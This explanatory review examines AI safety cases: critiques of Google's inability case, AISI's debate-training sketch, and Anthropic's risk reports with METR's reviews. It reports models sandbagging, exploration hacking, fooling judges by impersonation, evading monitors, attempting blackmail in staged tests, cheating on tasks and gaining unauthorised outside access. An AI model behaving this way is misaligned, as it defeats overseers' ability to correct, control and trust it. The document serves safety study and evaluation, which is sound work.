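Two members of the team used confirmation measures to assess how much evidence the test results provide. Suppose a model fails one of Google's awareness tests, in which it has to notice that a setting on its computer is limiting its work. A failure is 90% likely if the model lacks this particular skill and 10% likely if it has it. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a reviewer who was 50% sure before the test that the model lacks the skill should now be 90% sure.

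The same result gives much less support to the broader claim that the model lacks basic situational awareness in deployment. A failure is again 90% likely if the claim is true. But a model with plenty of awareness might also fail, because it gave up too soon, used its tools badly or would normally have learned about its situation from a prompt. If a failure is 50% likely when the claim is false, the ratio falls to 1.8, and the reviewer's confidence in the claim rises only from 50% to about 64%.

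More tests help only if they are different. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests involve the same thing, noticing that a configuration file needs changing, so the set contains only about three distinct tests. For a model that failed them all, multiplying the ratio eleven times or three times gives very different answers:

$$1.8^{11} \approx 643 \qquad\qquad 1.8^{3} \approx 5.8$$

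Starting from 50%, the reviewer would end up 99.8% sure after eleven independent tests, but only 85% sure after three. (All the probabilities here are invented.)

The team published no such figures. It considered the likelihoods too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. Its main doubts were also about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use, which an exact figure would not settle. It gave verdicts in words instead, on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

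| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the real ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Nearly all the support for stealth came from two tests, in which a model had to hide its traces or get past an automated monitor. A model might do poorly on the test of strategic rule breaking only because it was bad at planning. The team thought the other two tests, on patterns in oversight and on steering people's decisions, provided little evidence about stealth. In one of its counter-cases, it counted them as weak evidence against Google's claim.

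The two members who did the weighing found it a valuable discipline but its outputs "not directly useful". They recommend it if a team has time. The invented example suggests why, since its most important finding, that the eleven tests amount to roughly three, comes from reading the tests closely, and a reviewer needs that finding before the arithmetic can be meaningful.

### Three counter-cases

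A list of defeaters does not show which doubts are enough to reject a case. The reviewers therefore built three counter-cases, none of which tries to show that the model would do severe harm. All three concern the same graph:

```
Counter-case 1: The tests cannot establish that the abilities are absent.
    Any one of these is enough:
        The model may have sandbagged.
        The awareness tests cover too little.
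        The stealth tests overlap and give mixed results.
        Testing from outside cannot give the assurance required.
        The tests cannot tell "unable" from "chose not to".
        Google relies on only one type of evidence.
Counter-case 2: Google has not justified its reliance on human oversight.
        It does not specify what the oversight consists of.
        It asserts that oversight of people prevents severe harm.
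        AI systems are faster, more numerous and harder to review.
        Commercial pressure is likely to weaken oversight.
        Reviewers get tired, trust machines too much and can be misled.
Counter-case 3: Tests of a product are not enough without assurance
                about the company.
    Any one of these is enough:
        Results for one version may not hold for the next.
        The model may have tampered with the test software.
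        Nobody has clear authority to stop a deployment.
        The company may lack a culture of safety.
```

The argument about testing from outside has the widest consequences, because it applies to every inability case that depends on tests. The reviewers note that industries facing severe harm typically demand failure rates of around one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why tests alone cannot show that a system meets this standard. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid this because they understand their designs and have good reason to expect few or no critical faults before testing starts, but nobody understands a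 language model that well.

The comparison is inexact. A rate per hour describes failures that occur at unpredictable times, whereas an ability is fairly stable, so a few hard tests can be good evidence that a model lacks it. Google also had not promised any particular failure rate. But the argument is right that the case lacks a reason, other than test scores, to expect the ability to be absent.

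The second counter-case weakens this argument the most. The high bar for stealth depends entirely on oversight, and Google's own results include models that swayed people's decisions undetected at least a third of the time. Much of the evidence demanded in the third counter-case, such as evidence about staff competence, falls outside an inability argument. It is fair to demand this evidence from a company about to deploy a dangerous system, but its absence shows only that the published case is incomplete. The third counter-case's point about versions does apply directly, since Google relied on its March results for the May model.

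The reviewers drew two of their counter-cases as detailed graphs but left the graphs out of the paper to save space. Readers therefore see the reviewers' own arguments only as prose, although the reviewers ask developers for structured arguments.

### What the structure added

The reviewers had little contact with Google. They asked what the top-level claim meant before they started, and Google could comment on a draft near the end. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has worked much more closely with Anthropic when reviewing that company's risk reports.) The reviewers spent much of their effort producing the system model, the routes to harm and the grading of risk, all of which they thought a developer should provide. With closer contact, they might have rejected the case within weeks and asked for the missing documents.

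The team credits Assurance 2.0 with revealing its concerns, but its records show that, after first reading the case, members had already written down many of the doubts they later developed. Those with more experience of AI and safety work had spotted more. No second team reviewed the same case without the method, so nobody can tell how much the later steps added. The team also left some early doubts undeveloped in the structured work. One was whether Google's argument was about inability or control. Another was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might manage it only some of the time.

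The structure made the objections easier to answer. Google could acknowledge a general complaint that oversight may not work without addressing it. Attaching the same doubt to C1.1.1.2 makes clear that Google needs evidence about how well reviewers and monitors perform, and that the bar for stealth depends on their performance. The team still did not estimate its confidence in the top-level claim. Under Assurance 2.0, an estimate would have been premature because Google had neither refuted the defeaters nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

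Some of the team later tried to use the case in an August 2026 paper on understanding. Barrett and colleagues imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They took Google's case as a ready-made component but had to withdraw its claim about oversight, because RobotCorp would be doing the overseeing. They built a new argument about how the company would check the agent's code and shut the agent down if necessary. This raised questions that had not arisen in the original case, including how long a response would take after someone detected a problem, and what to do about code already running in customers' robots.

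## A case for an aligned model, based on training by debate

If a model is able to scheme, its developer may try to show that it won't. Such arguments belong to the family that Clymer and colleagues called trustworthiness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) contains the first detailed graph of such an argument. Its four authors, all at AISI, had no model to release, and much of the evidence the argument needed did not exist. They concluded that the argument was not strong with current techniques, and used the graph to work out what research would make it stronger.

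### How debate training works

Developers usually train a model by rewarding the answers that people, or models standing in for people, judge to be good. This stops working once the answers are too hard to judge. In debate training, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one copy of the model answers a question and another copy argues that the answer is wrong. A judge picks the winner, which receives the reward. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, the model should learn to be honest.

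The judge does not have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has written a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value, and after a few exchanges the dispute comes down to which version of a library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

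A single debate follows only one path through all the possible arguments and counterarguments. If both debaters are skilled, the winner should be the side that would have won if the judge had heard every argument. Buhl and colleagues call that exhaustive process M. Running M would take far too many resources, and debate is meant to reach the same answers with far fewer.

### The research assistant and its graph

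In the sketch, an AI company uses the model as an assistant in its own research. One copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for about 12 hours, does work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Another copy advises staff but cannot run code. This second copy needs a separate argument, covering risks such as manipulation, and the developers must also show that the two copies are safe together.

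The main worry is that the model sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The graph for the copy in the datacentre looks like this, in shortened form:

```
Main claim: The research agent does not cause unacceptable outcomes.
  C1.1: It makes errors in at most a fraction ε of cases.
    C2.1: Training has taught it to play the debate game well.
      C3.1: Good play takes only a realistic amount of computing.
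          Evidence: a proof
      C3.2: Training has settled down.
          Evidence: more training brings little gain
      C3.3: It has settled on nearly the best play possible.
        C4.1: Training can find such play in a realistic time.
            Evidence: weak, from a simpler type of game
        C4.2: The main danger is that the model avoids exploring.
            Evidence: (blank)
        C4.3: The model has not avoided exploring.
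            Evidence: a guarantee that nobody can yet give
    C2.2: A model that plays well errs in at most a fraction ε'.
      C3.4: Its answers match M's, apart from small disturbances.
          Evidence: a proof
      C3.5: M's answers are mostly true, even when disturbed.
        C4.4: Step-by-step argument leads to the truth.
            Evidence: theoretical arguments
        C4.5: The judges are accurate.
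          C5.1: People make few systematic errors.
              Evidence: trial debates
          C5.2: The model that stands in for them is faithful.
              Evidence: tests showing that it cannot scheme
        C4.6: Small disturbances do not change M's answers.
            Evidence: (blank)
    C2.3: The error rate does not drift above ε during use.
        Evidence: training continues throughout
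  C1.2: Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.
    C2.4: The agent cannot sabotage research.
      C3.6: Sabotage would take at least Z bad actions.
          Evidence: threat modelling
      C3.7: The agent cannot take that many in one run.
          Evidence: a calculation
    C2.5: It cannot smuggle out malicious code.   (not developed)
    C2.6: It cannot escape from the datacentre.   (not developed)
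```

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The main threat to C3.4 is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice, the debater who answers, says that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob, her opponent, can quickly test the number and show that it is not prime, so one of her claims must be false. But to find which one, he would have to factor the number, and neither of them can do that.

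The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, a version of the game in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. He gives a probability for each of her claims, and she has to pick a claim whose probability he got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she gets little reward.

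Buhl and colleagues described the proof that this works as forthcoming. Brown-Cohen and colleagues supplied it, but the main theorem in an early version contained an error, which three of the six authors found and fixed. The July 2026 version shows that an honest debater can win without using much more compute than its opponent, which supports C3.1 and C3.4. It assumes that Alice can answer every sub-question and that her argument is stable. An argument has stability $s$ if its conclusion changes with probability at most $s \times p$ whenever each sub-claim has probability at most $p$ of being wrong.

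Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and $s$ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one wrong study is enough, and $s$ is 50. An honest debater can lose with an unstable argument, so instability makes the method less useful, but it does not make false answers win.

The theorem is demanding even for stable arguments. For a debate with $d$ levels, Alice answers correctly with a probability of more than $1 - 5\delta$ if training gets the debaters to within

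$$\frac{\delta}{s^{\,d+1}}$$

of the best possible play. The assumptions may also fail on no more than that fraction of questions. With $s = 4$, three levels and $\delta = 1\%$, the limit is about 0.00004, or one question in 25,600, for a guarantee of 95% accuracy. Real debates might do better than the worst case that the theorem allows for. Still, "nearly the best play" in C2.1 may have to be very near indeed before C2.2 is any use.

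*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthened C3.1 and C3.4 with a simpler game. Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too unstable or pick one of her sub-claims at random for further debate, using probabilities chosen to suit the argument. In the drug example, if Alice is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she counts in its favour must be false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. Over three levels his chance is at least one in 64, so about 300 debates would catch her 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 of them. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average.

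But Li and colleagues also proved that no game can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The safety case therefore still depends on C4.6, and nobody has shown that typical arguments about AI research are stable.

### How good the judges are

Buhl and colleagues expected accurate judging (C4.5) to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The amount of checking may be manageable, since Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But this result helps little if the judge misreads those bits.

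The evidence on people is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 non-experts. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, then read a debate and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while an exchange with a single advocate made no significant difference. The low starting accuracy was expected, because the experiments were designed so that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief. The improvement supports C5.1, but judges who are still wrong 42% of the time would be a poor source of rewards. With weighted voting by groups of judges, accuracy reached 65.3%.

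In the same study, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. These results count against C5.2 if the developer replaces its human judges with an ordinary model. A model trained to imitate those judges might do better.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports a systematic error of the kind that C5.1 rules out. Each of 369 people read one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, although no single type of trick had a statistically significant effect. The team had kept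 only versions that swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary trick might have a smaller effect, but training would also select the tricks that work.

Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic errors because random ones should cancel out over many debates. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that misjudged debates can do more harm than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from examples, where $k$ wrong labels add roughly $k$ mistakes. The paper constructs problems that a learner could otherwise master after $d$ mistakes, and proves that $k$ misjudged debates cause a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. The proof allows the misjudgements to fall in the worst possible places, so it does not contradict the claim about random errors. However, a debater that earns rewards by misleading the judge has an incentive to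 make the errors non-random.

The form of a debate can mislead even good judges. Researchers often rely on experience that is hard to turn into a step-by-step argument, so correct claims that rest on it may lose. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim would miss the change. Buhl and colleagues list both problems as defeaters to C4.4 and note that prover-estimator debate does not prevent the shift in meaning.

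### Whether training finds honest play

A model may not learn to play honestly, even if there is a proof that honest play can win. Lechner and colleagues found problems on which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This weakens C4.1, at least as a general claim.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the model only wrote solutions. It learned to fool the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution. The judge stayed reliable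 for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without debate. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap.

The debaters seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, which is the sort of evidence C3.2 requires. The team could not explain why accuracy levelled off below 77.3%. Training may have settled on play that was stable but not the best (a failure of C3.3), or the best play against this judge may not produce correct answers (a failure of C2.2). A developer would need to know which, because more training might fix the first problem but not the second.

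The result also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The team thinks debaters will fool the judge by default unless the developer restricts them. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

Debate may also help only when the critic knows more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training them. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. In the other two it made no difference, because the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to summarise criticisms instead of checking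 them. The team describes the experiment as a test of one narrow prerequisite of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

C4.3 concerns a more deliberate kind of failure. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour that a model tries. A model could hide a good counterargument from people by never using it, and training would converge as if the counterargument did not exist. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and want a guarantee that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to hold Alice fixed while training Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues expect a guarantee to require new methods for looking inside models.

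*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can resist training in this way, although simple forms were detectable. This makes C4.3 harder to take for granted. Kenton and colleagues found slight evidence for C4.3, in that models told to give wrong answers learned to give right ones when right answers won more debates. But an instruction in a prompt is a much weaker obstacle than a goal of the model's own.

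### Small errors and disastrous ones

A model might be honest in training and change its behaviour once deployed. To support C2.3, the company puts the agent's answers and actions through the same kind of debate throughout deployment and regularly retrains it. This branch can be no stronger than C2.2, because further training does not correct an error that the judges reward.

C1.2 depends on the stakes being low, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let $L$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the delay before retraining and $T$ the number of decisions. Leaving out constant factors, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with a fully aligned model, would be at most:

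$$L k \sqrt{T} + L\,\varepsilon'\,T$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per decision. The first part becomes $Lk/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as the model makes more decisions, while the second part stays at $L\varepsilon'$. If the worst decision wastes an afternoon and the error rate is 1%, the company loses about 1% of an afternoon per decision from the second part. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, $L$ is so large that the guarantee is useless.

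Sabotaging a paper should take many bad actions, because the company accepts the paper only if it survives several debates. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the agent gets 1% of them wrong, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But 1% is an average. An agent that made no errors in 99 runs and got all 1,000 actions wrong in the next would have the same error rate. (These figures are invented.)

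Buhl and colleagues assume that a scheming model would place its errors where they do the most harm. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the model from planning across runs, but they point out that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. For example, every copy might follow the same rule, behaving well unless the research is important. Repeated debates over the final paper don't solve this if all the judges share the bias that the paper exploits.

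For high-stakes uses, the team suggests debating many possible actions before the model takes one. It also hopes that people are less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones. It is far from confident in either idea.

### Combining several flawed arguments

Buhl and colleagues do not expect debate to be enough on its own. A developer could add tests of the model's behaviour, such as fake opportunities to misbehave, or evidence from the model's internal workings. They suggest that independent arguments might together make a decent case even if each has flaws.

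That is true if the arguments are independent, but branches that share a cause of failure add much less than they seem to. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they can fail, to see how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap.

The ways these arguments could fail may overlap heavily, because a model that recognises when its developers are training or testing it could both avoid exploring during debates and ignore the fake opportunities. Evidence from inside the model seems more independent, since the model presumably has less control over it. But the exploration guarantee would probably need the same kind of tools for examining the model's internals, so a fault in those tools could damage both arguments. A developer who combined the arguments would need a separate claim that they fail for different reasons. The published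 graph covers only debate, so it has no such claim.

### Using the graph to plan research

Researchers can use the blank evidence boxes in this sketch to see what to work on, although a reviewer would reject a release case that contained them. Pfau (2025) explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that AISI's alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems so that people can work on them in parallel. The sketch became the basis for the alignment section of the institute's research agenda.

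This makes it easier to see what a new result leaves unsolved. For example, Li and colleagues improved the rules of debate, which strengthened C3.4 but did not make judges less susceptible to jargon. Nearly all the premises are necessary, but the theory and experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the rules of debate, the judges and the course of training. They barely address C2.3 and C1.2, although a developer would need both before giving the agent any work.

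The graph can also lead researchers to work on the wrong problem if its structure is mistaken. C4.2, the claim that exploration hacking is the main danger, has no evidence beneath it, and Buhl and colleagues call it "mostly a hunch". They acknowledge that training could get stuck on mediocre play without any scheming. If that is the more common failure, a perfect exploration guarantee would still leave C3.3 unsupported.

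## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic's risk reports, unlike the debate sketch, cover models that its staff and customers were already using. They serve much the same purpose as a safety case, but are written in prose, with numbered claims and no argument graph. METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed several of them with access to material the public cannot see. It has mostly agreed that the risk is low but has criticised Anthropic's reasons for thinking so.

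### From sketches to regular reports

In November 2024 Anthropic published sketches of three possible components of a safety case for more dangerous future models. They covered examining a model's internal workings, monitoring and restricting what it does, and studying what its training rewards.

The next year, the company tried writing a full argument about its model Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for duties that might arise under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Opus 4 was below the threshold that the pilot was preparing for, so no decision under the policy depended on the report. The report came out in October 2025 and did not cover two newer models that Anthropic already had.

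When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it expected later models to come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research, and it committed to writing sabotage reports for them. The second report, on Opus 4.6, fulfilled that commitment. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes this explanation from 11 February 2026, the day the report came out.

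Version 3 of the scaling policy followed the same month. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk from the company's models. Anthropic also says it will work towards having outsiders review these reports publicly. In the 14 August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

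### The pilot report redrawn as a graph

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that this risk is very low for Opus 4, though not negligible. The report gives no probability because Anthropic doubted that anyone understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on a figure.

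Anthropic makes three general claims about the model and applies them to nine "pathways", which are events that could later lead to a catastrophe. The graph below is a reconstruction. Only Claims 1 to 3 are numbered in the report.

```
Claim R: Misaligned actions by Opus 4 add very little to the risk
         of a later catastrophe.
    Side-warrant W1: Nearly all of that risk passes through the nine
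                     pathways or others much like them.
    Claim P: Each of the nine pathways adds little risk.
        Claim 1: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
            Evidence: capability tests, errors in everyday use,
                      similar faults in earlier models
        Claim 2: On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its
                 reasoning or cover its tracks.
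            Claim 1 (again)
            Evidence: three tests of sabotage, earlier models
        Claim 3: It is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.
            Evidence: an audit of its behaviour, monitoring in use
            Side-warrant W2: It was not faking good behaviour.
                Claim 2 (again)
        Claim M: Anthropic would notice enough attempts at sabotage
                 to prevent serious harm.
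            Evidence: automated checks, code review, staff reports
            Side-warrant W3: Attempts would leave visible signs.
                Claim 2 (again)
        Further evidence that applies only to particular pathways
```

For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. It then rates the reasons for reassurance:

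| Pathway | Frequency and complexity | Lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | High, low | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in company code | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Moderate, moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaks that damage the company | Low, low | Moderate | Weak |
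| Escaping and operating independently | Low, high | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Moderate, high | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in governments | High, moderate | Strong | Moderate |

The lack of dangerous goals (Claim 3) is at least a moderate reason on every pathway, while monitoring is a strong reason on only one. But Anthropic can trust its audit of the model's goals only if Opus 4 was not faking its behavior, and its main reason for ruling that out is Claim 2. Monitoring also depends on Claim 2. Anthropic's prose describes capability limits, the lack of dangerous goals, similarity to earlier models and safeguards as separate "pillars", but Claim 2 appears three times in the graph, so if it were false, the cases for Claim 3 and for monitoring would both weaken too.

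The evidence for Claim 2 includes three tests. In the first, SHADE-Arena, a model has to do an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In the second, Opus 4 had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose, and its work was usually either obviously sabotaged or adequate. The third measured whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to avoid being caught by spot checks, and Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability in any of these tests.

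For Claim 3, the audit used well over a dozen methods and hundreds of hours of human testing. In extreme staged situations, the model sometimes tried blackmail, but it nearly always openly described what it was doing. The audit's methods had caught flaws that researchers planted in other models to test them.

### A question about training

METR received a draft of the report on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by its stress-testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on.

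One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, and much of the support for Claim 2 comes from reading that reasoning. Anthropic first said that any pressure from such penalties was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic attributes the mistake to internal miscommunications that became clear only because of METR's questions.

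METR agreed with the overall conclusion, with Claim 1 and with the claims about all nine pathways. It "mostly" agreed with Claims 2 and 3. Its main objection, in the graph's terms, was to the support for W2. Claim 2 covers complex tasks, but recognising a test may be simple. A model might learn in training to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, without reasoning about it in text. The audit could then be misleading even if Claim 2 were true, so the objection is an undercutting defeater. METR also thought the trial with planted flaws proved little about subtle misalignment, because those flaws were common and easy to trigger. It could not tell how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data.

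METR still considered the risk low because of Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. It had planned to check them by interviewing staff, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

### Opus 4.6 and the lack of incidents

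For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reorganised the argument into four claims and dropped leaks from the list of pathways. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict on each claim:

| Claim, shortened | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree |
| 2. An alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
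| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Agree |

Claim 2 is of little use without Claim 3, because if a model could hide its goals, an assessment would also find no evidence of them. METR was uncertain about Claim 3 because Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios and had not studied in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial. Opus 4.6 also still cheated on some tasks.

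METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees. On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had faults and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

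METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model has no such evidence. Like the Nimrod's flying record, a record without major incidents is also weak evidence about dangers that arise only in rare conditions, and it depends on somebody noticing when things go wrong.

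*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that an earlier search had missed. They showed that in January, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. This happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but it does show that an incident involving this very model could go unnoticed for about seven months. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into finding and recording incidents.

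### The August 2026 report

The periodic Risk Reports cover more than sabotage. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February edition's argument that models automating research and development posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR did not think the Risk Report adequately supported that conclusion.

The August edition mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It treats known misalignment separately from misalignment that Anthropic may have missed. The most worrying kind would be severe, pervasive and undetected. Anthropic calls this "very unlikely" based on four sub-claims, none of which is stronger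 than "unlikely". The sub-claims rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models and an alignment assessment.

The same problem may undermine all four reasons. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would weaken the alignment assessment, and perhaps also Anthropic's conclusions from assessing earlier models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also considered whether a misaligned model might sandbag to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

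Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

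### Evidence that the public cannot see

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. The redactions in its own report mattered more, because Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples missing from the public version that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Redactions had seemed a smaller problem in 2025. METR found them reasonable after considering their extent, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between commercial interests and openness, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. In the March 2026 review, METR marked some objections as resolved by private correspondence, so readers often can't tell what changed its mind.

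By November 2026, METR had far more access, although the public could check far less. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The wider investigation found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another commentary by Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down.

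METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR responded with a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

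### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR's October verdict is consistent. METR could reject the argument and still accept its conclusion for a simpler reason, which was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Much as Balesni and colleagues did for scheming, a developer can multiply three chances: that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, that an able model is misaligned, and that nobody stops it. Suppose the developer puts these figures at 1%, 5% and 20%. The risk is then one in 10,000. A reviewer who gives no credit to the evidence about alignment and monitoring would set the last two figures to 100% and get a risk of 1%. Both might call that low. If the next model is 50% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the developer's figure rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 50%. (The figures are invented, and METR did not dismiss the other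 evidence completely.)

Agreement about today's model can therefore hide a large disagreement about the next one. METR's verdict depends on its own argument, which no longer holds once models become capable enough. Anthropic would then have to rely on the evidence about alignment and monitoring that METR found inadequate.

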